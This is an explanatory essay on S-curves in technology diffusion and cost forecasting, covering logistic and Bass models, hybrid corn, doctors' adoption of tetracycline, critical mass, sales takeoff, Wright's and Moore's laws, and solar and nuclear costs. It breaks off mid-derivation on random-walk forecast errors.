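# S-curves and sudden acceleration in technology, and their use in forecasting

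## What S-curves are and what they measure

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Forecasters use it to describe how a technology spreads among its users and how its performance changes as engineers work on it. The mobile phone is a well-documented case, and its early decades gave little sign of its later growth. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, opened its first mobile service in St. Louis in 1946, with equipment that weighed 80 pounds and filled the trunk of a car. According to American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025), most of the early systems could serve only about 250 subscribers before the crowding became unbearable. As late as 1968, some officials at the Federal Communications Commission, which allots radio frequencies, still considered the car phone a luxury. Motorola demonstrated the first hand-held cell phone in 1973. It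 weighed nearly two pounds and allowed only minutes of talk.

*Toward Mobility*, from the trade publication WatersTechnology, reports that in 1980 the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million. (Other retellings date the forecast slightly later and give the figure as worldwide.) By 1991 the United States had 7.5 million subscribers, according to the consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992), about eight times McKinsey's forecast for 2000. Yet that was only 3% of the population, so an observer in 1991 could just as fairly have called the mobile phone a runaway success or a niche product.

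The level at which an S-curve flattens is its ceiling, or asymptote. The inflection point is the moment of fastest absolute growth, after which growth slows. Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. American mobile subscriptions doubled almost four times between 1991 and 2000, so their doubling time averaged about two years and four months.

The pattern is common among technologies that succeed. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their diffusion curves, which track their spread among possible users, are remarkably alike. Because the sample includes only mature technologies, it can't show how many young ones never reach maturity.

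### Performance, cost and three measures of use

People draw S-curves for different quantities. A performance curve tracks how well a technology works or what it costs over time, such as the weight of a phone or the price of a solar panel. Adoption curves track use, which people measure in at least three ways. Cumulative stock is everything in service at a given date. Annual additions are the units that buyers put into service in one year. Market share is the technology's part of some larger total, such as all the electricity a country consumes.

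A technology's performance and adoption can rise at different times. Between 1946 and 1973, the weight of a mobile phone fell from 80 pounds to about two, while a shortage of radio channels kept the number of subscribers tiny. Adoption can also keep growing after a product has stopped improving much, as it reaches people who don't yet have one. Physics and engineering limit performance, while the number of possible users limits adoption. Sales can also keep rising for years after the price has settled, because buyers respond much more to how low a price is than to how fast it is falling.

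Annual additions and cumulative stock both measure a technology's use. If retirements are ignored, annual additions are the slope of the cumulative stock, so the stock accelerates while additions grow and rises in a straight line while they hold steady. The stock's inflection point is the year additions peak.

Headlines about a shrinking solar market and about record solar capacity can both be correct, because annual additions can fall while total capacity grows. Installers added a record 664 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). Additions grew by 12% that year, after growing by 32% in 2024 and 85% in 2023. The association expected them to fall by 8% in 2026, to 612 gigawatts. Total capacity had passed 3,000 gigawatts early in 2026, so even the lower additions would increase it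 by about a fifth. Solar's share of world electricity demand, around 9% in 2025, also depends on how fast total demand grows.

Sales continue after the stock stops growing. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) highlights this later phase, in which factories produce mainly to replace units at the end of their service life. If the stock holds steady at 100 million machines and each lasts 20 years, manufacturers sell an average of five million a year.

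A forecaster knows beforehand that a market share cannot exceed 100%, although it may level off well below that. Stocks, additions and most measures of performance have no such obvious limit, so the forecaster has to estimate one.

### The logistic curve

The best-known equation for an S-curve is the logistic:

dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/L)

Here Y is the growing quantity, for example the number of adopters, t is time, and dY/dt is how fast Y is growing. L is the ceiling. The constant k is the proportional growth rate at the start, when Y is tiny compared with L. The term kY alone would give exponential growth, because the more adopters there are, the more they add. The term 1 − Y/L is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, and it shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as Y rises. The product of kY and 1 − Y/L is largest when Y is half of L, so that is when a logistic curve grows fastest.

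Solving the equation gives the value of Y at any time:

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here e is a constant equal to about 2.718, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Well before t₀ the curve is almost exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/k (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). The slowdown after t₀ mirrors the acceleration before it. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on forecasting energy technologies, identifies this symmetry and the near-exponential start as the two defining traits of the logistic; other S-curve formulas relax one or both.

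A little rearrangement puts the solution in a handier form:

Y/(L − Y) = e^(k(t − t₀))

The left-hand side is the odds of adoption, which is the number who have adopted divided by the number who will adopt later. The odds grow exponentially at the constant rate k throughout the curve.

Suppose one person in a thousand owns a product, everyone will eventually own it, and the odds (the ratio of owners to non-owners) double every year. The odds start at 1 to 999. After five years they are 32 to 999, so about 3% of people own the product. After ten years they are 1,024 to 999, or 51%, and after 13 years 89% of people own it.

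| Year | Odds of adoption | Share adopted | Gain over previous year (percentage points) | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 100% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% | 1.5 | 97% |
| 8 | 256 to 999 | 20.4% | 9.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% | 16.7 | 49% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 999 | 89.1% | 8.7 | 11% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% | 2.8 | 3% |

The last two columns measure growth differently. Growth in percentage points is fastest around year ten, while growth as a percentage of the previous level is fastest at the start and declines from then on.

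A graph with an ordinary vertical axis shows the first of these. The line is almost flat for five years, turns upward around year seven, is steepest at year ten and has nearly flattened by year 15. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the same series is steepest at the start. It stays close to a straight line for the first six or seven years, then bends towards the horizontal. The odds doubled in year seven as they had in every other year, so the process itself had not changed. Growth appeared to accelerate because the number being doubled had become large enough to notice.

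The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation in 1838 as a model of population growth, after his teacher Quetelet asked him to look into the impossible values that endless exponential growth implies. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) describes how Verhulst later fitted the curve through only three observations and estimated population ceilings of 6.6 million for Belgium and 40 million for France. By the time Cramer wrote, the two countries had 10.2 and 58.7 million people. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, who rediscovered the curve in 1920, also set the ceiling too low, at 197 million for the United States. The economist Zvi Griliches applied S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states in 1957. In 1962 the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted adopters by how early they take up an innovation, from "innovators" (the first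 2.5%) to "laggards" (the last 16%). The consultant Richard Foster applied the idea to performance in 1986. According to Farnam Street's summary, he argued that change blindsides companies that do not understand the limits of their technology.

### Six ways to misread a curve

Verhulst's equation was sound, but the ceilings he drew from it were badly wrong. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Tankwa similarly argues that the main problem with S-curves usually lies in how people interpret them. Tankwa groups the errors under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon.

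The geographic level at which a curve is fitted matters when places are moving in opposite directions. In October 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF expected worldwide solar installations to fall from 655 gigawatts in 2025 to 584 in 2026. (Its figure for 2025 differs slightly from SolarPower Europe's.) The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026) breaks this down into a fall from 383 to 271 gigawatts in China and a rise from 272 to 313 everywhere else, so a curve fitted to the world total describes neither trend.

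It is hard to tell what stage a technology has reached while it is still spreading. Tankwa is especially wary of the formative phase, the early years of small-scale use and experiment before takeoff (the start of rapid growth), because people easily place too much confidence in a curve fitted to those years. If only half the population, rather than all of it, will ever want the product that one person in a thousand now owns, then with the same k, adoption after five years would be 3.0% instead of 3.1%, a gap that few surveys could detect. After 13 years it would be 47% instead of 89%. Real data from this phase are also less orderly than the example. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) examined national figures for wind and solar power and found that growth in the formative phase was erratic.

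One can read "object" as the thing the curve counts. Tankwa argues that stocks, additions, market shares and the substitution of one technology for another are not interchangeable. In Sweden in 1991, Arthur D. Little counted 133,000 new mobile phones against 115,000 new fixed lines. Mobile phones had overtaken fixed lines in additions, but their stock was still small, since only about 7 Swedes in 100 had a mobile subscription.

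Curves that look alike can serve different purposes, which causes confusion. Wagenvoort reserves the word "forecast" for a statement of probabilities derived from data and a statistical model. A projection is what a model yields under stated assumptions, with no probability attached, and a scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future might unfold. The International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, for example, describes an energy system that reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, so it would be a mistake to quote its solar figures as the agency's forecast.

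BloombergNEF's successive estimates of new solar capacity in 2026 show the effect of horizon, or how far ahead a curve is supposed to hold. In early 2025 the firm expected 753 gigawatts. By December 2025 its estimate was 649, and by October 2026 it was 584, as pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports. The first estimate, made less than two years before the last, was 29% higher. Forecasts for 2050 could be much further off, and one year's fall in installations is weak evidence about where solar's ceiling lies.

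Interpretation is perhaps the hardest of the six to get right, because a curve's shape can suggest the wrong cause. Copying makes an S-curve more likely, but Hoppitt and colleagues (2010), who studied how learned behaviour spreads through a group, showed that individuals who learn entirely on their own can produce one too. They examined the number of steps in a task, among other factors. If nobody can complete the task before mastering every step, the first completions come slowly even without copying. Tankwa therefore treats S-curves as empirical regularities, not as causal mechanisms or universal laws. A forecaster still needs to know the cause, because growth that depends on word of mouth and growth that depends on falling prices will stall for different reasons.

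## How adoption spreads from a few users to most

Two explanations of how people take up a technology lead to the same S-curve. In the first, contagion, users influence non-users, and adoption spreads much as an infection would. In the second, people differ in how much they would gain from the technology, and each adopts, without any influence from others, when the benefit exceeds a personal threshold. A steadily falling cost then brings in more of them every year. In Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* (2000), contagion (the "epidemic" model) is the most common explanation of the S-curve, and the model of differing users (the "probit" model) is its leading rival. A product's past sales often fit both models, but their forecasts diverge when the price stops falling or a government changes its policy.

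### Contagion and the Bass model

The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed in 1961 that new processes spread among industrial firms by contagion. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a share P of firms has adopted and firms meet at random. The chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fixed fraction of those meetings leads the non-user to adopt, P grows at the rate kP(1 − P), where k is a constant. This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100%.

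Contagion alone can't get started, since with no users there is nobody to copy. Frank Bass solved this problem in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by letting some people buy without any prompting from earlier buyers. The Bass equation is:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have bought so far, and M is the number who eventually will. The constant p is the yearly rate at which those who haven't yet bought do so independently. The constant q measures how much earlier buyers add to that rate, and its effect grows with N/M, the fraction of the market already reached. If q is larger than p, sales peak at this time after launch:

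ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With illustrative values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, q/p is 12.7, its natural logarithm is 2.54, and dividing by 0.41 gives a peak after about 6.2 years. Sales start at 3% of the eventual market per year and reach 11% per year at the peak, when 46% of eventual buyers have bought. Independent purchases make up only about a fifth of the total over the product's life, yet the date of the peak is sensitive to them. Halving p delays the peak to 8.2 years, and halving q delays it to 8.4. M does not appear in the formula, so doubling the market size doubles sales at the peak without changing its date.

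Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven consumer durables and reported that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. He interpreted p as innovation and q as imitation, but a good fit doesn't confirm that interpretation, because anything that makes purchases more likely over time can raise the estimate of q.

### Users who differ

David arrived at the rival account by studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain, which spread through the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper saved labour on every acre but cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. Farmers with the most grain bought first. Others followed as the machine became cheaper relative to the labour it saved, and after Cyrus McCormick improved his design. A small farmer might have known all about the reaper and been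 right not to buy one. The economist Stephen Davies later developed a similar model for industrial processes.

A numerical example shows how the S-curve arises. Suppose the maximum price people would pay for a product follows a bell curve, with an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $100. The price starts at $800 and falls by $50 a year, and each person buys as soon as it drops below their maximum.

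| Year | Price | Share who have bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 | 0.1% |
| 2 | $700 | 2.3% |
| 4 | $600 | 15.9% |
| 6 | $500 | 50.0% |
| 8 | $400 | 84.1% |
| 10 | $300 | 97.7% |

Adoption rises by about two percentage points in the first two years and by 34 points between years four and six, although the price falls by $100 in each period, because far more people have limits near $500 than near $800. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001) that when the price falls at a constant rate in such a population, adoption follows the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped. This curve is very hard to distinguish from a logistic over the usual range of data.

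David also derived an exact logistic without imitation. In his version the bell curve is lopsided, with a long upper tail (a log-logistic distribution), and the break-even point falls by a constant percentage each year. The odds of adoption then grow exponentially, and the constant k in the logistic equation is:

k = γλ

Here λ is the rate at which the break-even point falls, and γ is larger the more alike the users are. If the break-even farm size falls at 10% a year and γ is 4, then k is 0.4, and adoption at first doubles about every 1.7 years. A modest decline in cost can therefore produce rapid growth in use. The steepness of the curve doesn't measure how profitable the technology is, because k depends only on how fast the break-even point falls and how alike the users are.

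Buyers may also wait when they expect the price to keep falling. In a model David developed with Trond Olsen, a firm should buy a durable machine only when the yearly profit it adds covers the interest on the purchase price plus the amount the price will fall that year. With interest at 5%, a $1,000 machine with a steady price needs to earn $50 a year. If its price is falling by $200 a year, it needs to earn $250 to be worth buying now. People who expect rapid progress may therefore delay adopting a technology even when they are convinced it works.

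### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, and American farmers adopted it between the early 1930s and the 1950s. Zvi Griliches fitted a separate logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each of 31 states, and in 132 smaller districts within them. *Hybrid Corn*, his 1957 dissertation, describes how he chose each curve's ceiling by eye, trying different values until the data formed a straight line on logistic graph paper. He then fitted the line by least squares, leaving out observations below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling. This reduced each state's history to three numbers: a starting date (when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling), a slope and a ceiling.

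| State | Starting date | Slope | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | about 4 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | about 9 | 65% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | about 7 | 78% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | about 8 | 80% |

The curves fitted closely, and Griliches explained most of the differences between them by profit. The starting date depended mainly on the profits of seed producers. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and they went first to places with a lot of corn and so many potential customers. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between market density and date of entry, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where public research came late. Alabama's farmers were slow to plant hybrids partly because good ones were not on sale there until the mid-1940s.

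The slope depended on farmers' profits. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added more bushels where yields were already high. The gain was 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land producing 50, but only 3 or 4 on land producing 20. Farms with more acres of corn also had more to gain from switching. The same two factors helped explain the ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at about 30 to 60% of the acreage because they weren't profitable on the poorer land. Griliches warned that a ceiling could change if breeders produced better hybrids or the market for corn improved.

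These results show that economic conditions shaped the curves, but they don't establish why farmers took years to switch. Griliches thought farmers needed time to become convinced, and noted that almost none planted their whole acreage with hybrids the first time they tried them. David puts more weight on differences between farms. Getting the full benefit could require fertilizer tanks, new wells and enough credit to survive a failed harvest, so some well-informed farmers had good reason to hold back. David also points out that a curve for the whole country would be flatter than the curves for most states, because the states started at different times. Its gentle slope would therefore not be a sign of low profitability.

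The historian Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, challenges the assumption that hybrid corn was clearly more profitable from the start. Griliches took his estimate of its advantage from sources dated 1940 or later. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn in nearly every district and year of the Iowa field trials of 1926 to 1940, but Sutch argues that this did not give them an unambiguous economic advantage in 1936. He attributes the earliest adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that one hybrid could withstand dry weather, and later varieties yielded more. If Sutch is right, promotion and weather helped start the adoption that profit later sustained, and a forecaster in 1933 could not have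 used the economics of the seed to predict when adoption would begin.

### Contagion among doctors

The best-known dispute about contagion also centres on promotion. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussion, and used prescription records to see when each adopted the drug. The study, published as the book *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of a technology spreading through personal contacts.

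Van den Bulte and Lilien noticed that the study had left out marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the drug's first year, along with heavy journal advertising and visits from sales representatives. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three medical journals and added the counts to the records of 121 doctors over 17 months. By the end of that period, 105 of the doctors had adopted the drug. They estimated each doctor's chance of adopting it in a given month, using four measures of exposure to colleagues who had already adopted it.

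When advertising was left out, all four measures were statistically significant, although one only weakly. The odds of adoption were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest exposure as for one with none. Once advertising was included, none of the four was significant, but Lederle's advertising was. A model with advertising and no contagion fitted about as well as models with both. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) had already concluded from data on the same doctors that contagion was not the dominant factor.

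The reanalysis shows that the original evidence for contagion was weak, but it doesn't rule contagion out. Lederle's accumulated advertising and the number of colleagues who had adopted the drug rose together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects. The advertising figure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so it could reflect anything else that grew over time. The doctors' own accounts were mixed. Sales representatives were the most common first source of information about the drug (52%, against 10% for colleagues), but colleagues were the most common final source before adoption (28%, against 5% for sales representatives).

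Later evidence from Manhattan suggests that both forces can operate. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* finds contagion among nearby doctors even after controlling for marketing, individual salespeople and local conditions. The effect is modest. The study estimates the social multiplier of marketing, the further adoption that follows when doctors influence one another, at about 11%.

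### Critical mass

The adoption of some technologies depends more directly on other people's choices. A telephone or a messaging service is of little use until others have it too, so adoption may stall unless it reaches a critical mass, the number of users beyond which growth sustains itself. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) analysed such situations by giving each person a threshold measured in people instead of money. This threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

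Ten colleagues might each be willing to join a messaging service once a certain number of the others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 joins unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have joined. If the person with threshold 3 had a threshold of 4 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the service would stop at three users because nobody would be willing to be the fourth.

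Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot, with thresholds from 0 to 99. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. In general, the share taking part in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current level of participation. Growth stops when that share equals the current level. A survey of average attitudes could therefore fail to distinguish a product that will reach everyone from one that will stall.

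Falling costs can carry a product past this kind of barrier. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* models a market in which users differ, the cost of adoption falls steadily, and each person's benefit grows with the number of other users. Adoption rises smoothly if this network effect is weak, but if it is strong, a small further fall in cost eventually moves the market from few users to many. This jump is more likely when potential users are similar. In practice, people take time to notice how many others have joined, so the jump spreads out into an S-curve.

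Cabral also proposes tracking average use per adopter to distinguish the mechanisms. If users differ and the number of other users doesn't matter, the people with the most to gain adopt first, and average use falls as lighter users arrive. If adoption spreads by word of mouth alone, early and late adopters are similar and average use stays constant. When a product's value depends entirely on other users, average use should rise and then fall if users differ, but keep rising if adoption spreads by word of mouth.

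The spread of fax machines in America seems to fit the model in which users differ and network effects are strong. The number of machines rose sharply around 1987, and pages sent per machine first increased and then declined. But offices often shared a machine, and as prices fell, fewer people probably shared each one. Use per person may have kept rising while use per machine fell, so Cabral accepts that contagion could also explain the data.

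### When sales take off

The Bass curve rises smoothly from launch, but sales of many real products stay low for years and then jump. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied this takeoff in new household durables and found that sales rose by more than 400% on average. A product with tiny sales can grow by a large percentage without taking off, so they set a growth threshold that falls as existing sales rise. They defined takeoff as the first year in which a product's growth crosses this threshold. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90% of their categories.

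Across 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War, sales took off an average of six years after launch, when 1.7% of the market had bought and the price had fallen to 63% of its original level. Categories introduced before the war took 18 years. Many products took off when their price was near $1,000, $500 or $100. This is some evidence for thresholds, because a price that drops below a round number can bring in many buyers at once, whereas steady word of mouth would not suddenly multiply sales fivefold.

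Golder and Tellis then used price, market penetration and year of introduction to predict when a product would take off. The expected error averaged 1.9 years for a forecast made at launch and 1.2 years for one made a year ahead. Such forecasts can help a manager decide whether to keep supporting a product, but they are not precise enough for choosing the year to increase factory orders. The six-year average also covers only products that took off, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that a new product will.

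Diffusion researchers often begin their data at takeoff, in which case the Bass model's dates count from takeoff instead of launch. With the illustrative values of p and q, the peak in sales is then 6.2 years after takeoff. Takeoff comes an average of six years after launch, so sales peak about 12 years after launch.

The cause of a takeoff is less certain than its date. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that price and penetration aren't independent of sales, since higher sales can lead to lower prices. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* offers another explanation, in which the first versions of a product are primitive and sales take off after new firms enter and quality improves, perhaps with lower prices as well. If that is right, a forecaster who watched only the price could miss a takeoff caused by a better product.

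### When price or policy changes

In the earlier example, the product's price falls by $50 a year and reaches $600 in year four. If 16% of people own it by then and the price stops falling, adoption in the model of differing users stays at 16%, because everyone willing to pay $600 has already bought it. In the contagion model, adoption continues towards its ceiling, provided that the product is worth $600 to the remaining people and they just haven't been persuaded yet. The first four years of sales could look much the same in both models.

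A temporary $100 subsidy in year four would also have different effects under the two explanations. If users differ, adoption jumps from 16% to 50% as everyone with a limit between $500 and $600 buys at once. Sales stop when the subsidy ends and don't resume until the unsubsidised price falls below $500 two years later. The subsidy brings purchases forward without changing how many people eventually own the product. Under contagion, the extra owners persuade others, so the whole curve moves earlier. In the earlier example, where the odds double every year from one owner in a thousand, giving the product to seven more people in every thousand at the start moves the curve about three years earlier.

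Publicity and demonstrations can speed up contagion, but they do little for someone who already understands the product and finds it too expensive. A farmer with few acres of wheat would have been helped more by a cheaper reaper than by another demonstration. David notes that the model of differing users therefore raises doubts about programmes that promote technologies mainly by spreading information.

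Where critical mass matters, a brief intervention can have a permanent effect. In the office that stalled at three users, paying one of the people whose threshold is 4 to join would bring in everyone else. The payments could then stop, because the service would have enough users for all ten to want to stay.

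## How falling costs and rising use drive each other

Real prices often depend on sales, unlike the price in the earlier example of users who differ, which fell by $50 a year however many people bought. A manufacturer with more orders can cut costs by building a larger factory, buying specialised machines and learning to waste less material. Lower prices then attract customers who had found the product too expensive, and their orders raise production again. This loop can carry a technology from a handful of users to a mass market, provided somebody will pay the high early price.

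### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an airplane falls in a regular way as the total number built rises. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products. Wright's law is:

C = aX^(−b)

An experience curve is a rule by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, doubles. The equation is C = aX^(−b), where C is the cost of one unit, X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage fall, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b).

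If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. Ten doublings of cumulative production then reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, which is easy if only 100 units have been made but may be impossible if 100 million have.

*Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes Wright's law as the most widely used data-driven model of energy technology costs. Planners also apply it to fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built commercially. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) includes a learning rate for parts that factories could make repeatedly, such as magnet modules. That rate is an assumption, because there is no production record from which to measure it.

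Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. As a cost forecast, it means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever happens to production:

C = C₀e^(−rt)

C₀ is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then X = X₀e^(gt), and putting this into Wright's law gives:

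C = aX₀^(−b)e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law with r = bg, so a steady experience curve and a steady fall over time produce exactly the same cost record. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested both laws on 51 products and found that they forecast about equally well, because cumulative production had usually followed a fairly smooth exponential. The Wright's law forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

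Forecasts based on Moore's law and Wright's law diverge once production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if Moore's law holds. Under Wright's law and plausible paths for deployment, they expect $12 to $15, because each doubling of production would take longer. They consider it an open question which law to use.

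### Whether a subsidy would lower the cost

The choice matters most to a government considering subsidising early production. Suppose cumulative production grows by 40% a year, so it doubles about every two years, and cost falls by 20% per doubling, or roughly 10% a year. A subsidy then quadruples cumulative production within a few months. If experience causes the savings, cost falls by 36%, which would otherwise have taken about four years. If cost falls only with time, the government has bought many expensive units and the next one costs as much as before.

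Past data can make such a subsidy look better than it is. Lower prices bring in more buyers, which raises cumulative production, so an experience curve could appear even if production had no effect on cost. Adding a time trend to the analysis rarely shows whether production lowers costs, because cumulative production and time usually rise together too closely for statistics to separate their effects.

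Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying American military production during the Second World War. Demand depended mainly on military needs, not on price, and production surged and then fell instead of growing exponentially. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling as the total built rose.

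Using data on hundreds of ships, aircraft, vehicles and other products, the study attributes roughly half of the decline in cost to experience and half to a general trend over time. If that split applied to the example above, quadrupling cumulative production would lower the cost by about 20% instead of 36%. But the effect varied widely between products, and the study cannot separate workers' learning from research or investment that grew along with production. The results support subsidies for some technologies, but an average from wartime factories is a poor guide to how much any particular technology would gain.

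### Solar cells before the mass market

For decades, solar cells were expensive and only unusual customers bought them. Bell Laboratories announced the first practical silicon cell in 1954. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Pacific Standard's *Solar Cells From Space to Earth* gives a slightly higher price, at which a homeowner would have had to pay more than $1 million for enough cells to power a house.

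Satellites were the first real market for solar cells. According to the American Solar Energy Society, the first three satellites ran on batteries and went dead after weeks. Vanguard I, launched in 1958 with six solar cells, transmitted for six years. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, estimates that solar power could compete in space even when its electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the American wholesale price when he wrote. The space programme and the Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's solar cells in the 1960s and 1970s.

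Customers on the ground who had no convenient power line then began buying the cheaper cells. The cells went into telephone relay stations on mountaintops, offshore oil platforms and remote homes, and later into calculators, watches and toys. These buyers kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy prices were low and governments had lost much of their interest in alternatives. Solar could serve such different users because it works at any size. According to Nemet's later book, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, the largest installations are a billion times bigger than the smallest.

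Rooftops were a much larger market but initially needed public money. Japan introduced a rooftop subsidy in 1994, and installation costs fell by more than 65% over the next decade, according to MacroPolo (2021). The subsidy shrank on a published schedule and reached zero after ten years. Nemet argues that this predictability helped, because a large factory takes years to pay for itself and investors will build one only if they expect enough future demand. In his summary of the book, he credits Germany's guaranteed payments for solar electricity, introduced in 2000, with quadrupling the market. Chinese entrepreneurs then built factories on a far larger scale.

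Workers and managers getting better at their jobs through experience played only a small part in making solar panels cheaper. Nemet attributes almost all of the cost decline he studied to a hundredfold increase in factory size, a doubling of the panels' efficiency and cheaper silicon. Universities and government laboratories, which had no mass production to learn from, made 10 of 16 advances in record cell efficiency after 1980. Rising use still helped lower costs, because larger markets justified larger factories, but research also contributed.

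The price of solar rose from around 2005 to 2007, even though production was growing quickly. Nemet roughly estimates that more expensive materials caused half of the increase and that subsidised buyers' willingness to pay more caused the rest. In 2012 he still described solar as too expensive for widespread use without substantial further improvement. In 2019 he wrote that it was cheaper than any other form of electricity in sunny places.

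Most of the fall in the cost of solar power came before solar was an important source of electricity. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that the cost fell about a thousandfold between 1957 and 2005, and has fallen another tenfold since then. Solar was still expensive after the first drop, but the second transformed the electricity market by making solar cheaper than rival power sources.

### When production does not lower the cost

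Nuclear power began commercial operation in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar, but its costs rose while solar's fell. Farmer and Lafond show that the cost of electricity from new American plants generally rose by a factor of two or three, and they report that costs tended to rise in other countries too. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Some of the increase came from making plants safer, so the later plants were not quite the same product. Still, a forecaster who assumed that nuclear power would follow an experience curve would have wrongly predicted falling costs.

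Wind power shows how one part of a system can get cheaper while another does not. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Larger turbines generate cheaper power but are probably harder to install. If the turbine and everything else each make up half of a project's cost, even a free turbine would only halve the total. Solar panels have stayed a similar size, and the cost of installing them has fallen by 12% a year, as fast as the cost of the panels themselves.

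Technologies can also improve before they have any customers. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee documented such cases in *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (2015). Lafond and colleagues, in their wartime study, take this as a sign that production experience is not the main source of progress during the precommercial period. Laboratory research can drive improvement instead. Wright's law is of little use at this stage because there is almost no production to count, and a forecaster who watched only sales would miss the progress.

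### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past cost trends predict later costs. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, household appliances and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then ran a backtest, in which they forecast costs using only earlier data and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, most of them from just six years of data.

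Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. A bad year permanently raises the path from which later progress starts, so costs don't automatically return to the old trend line. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

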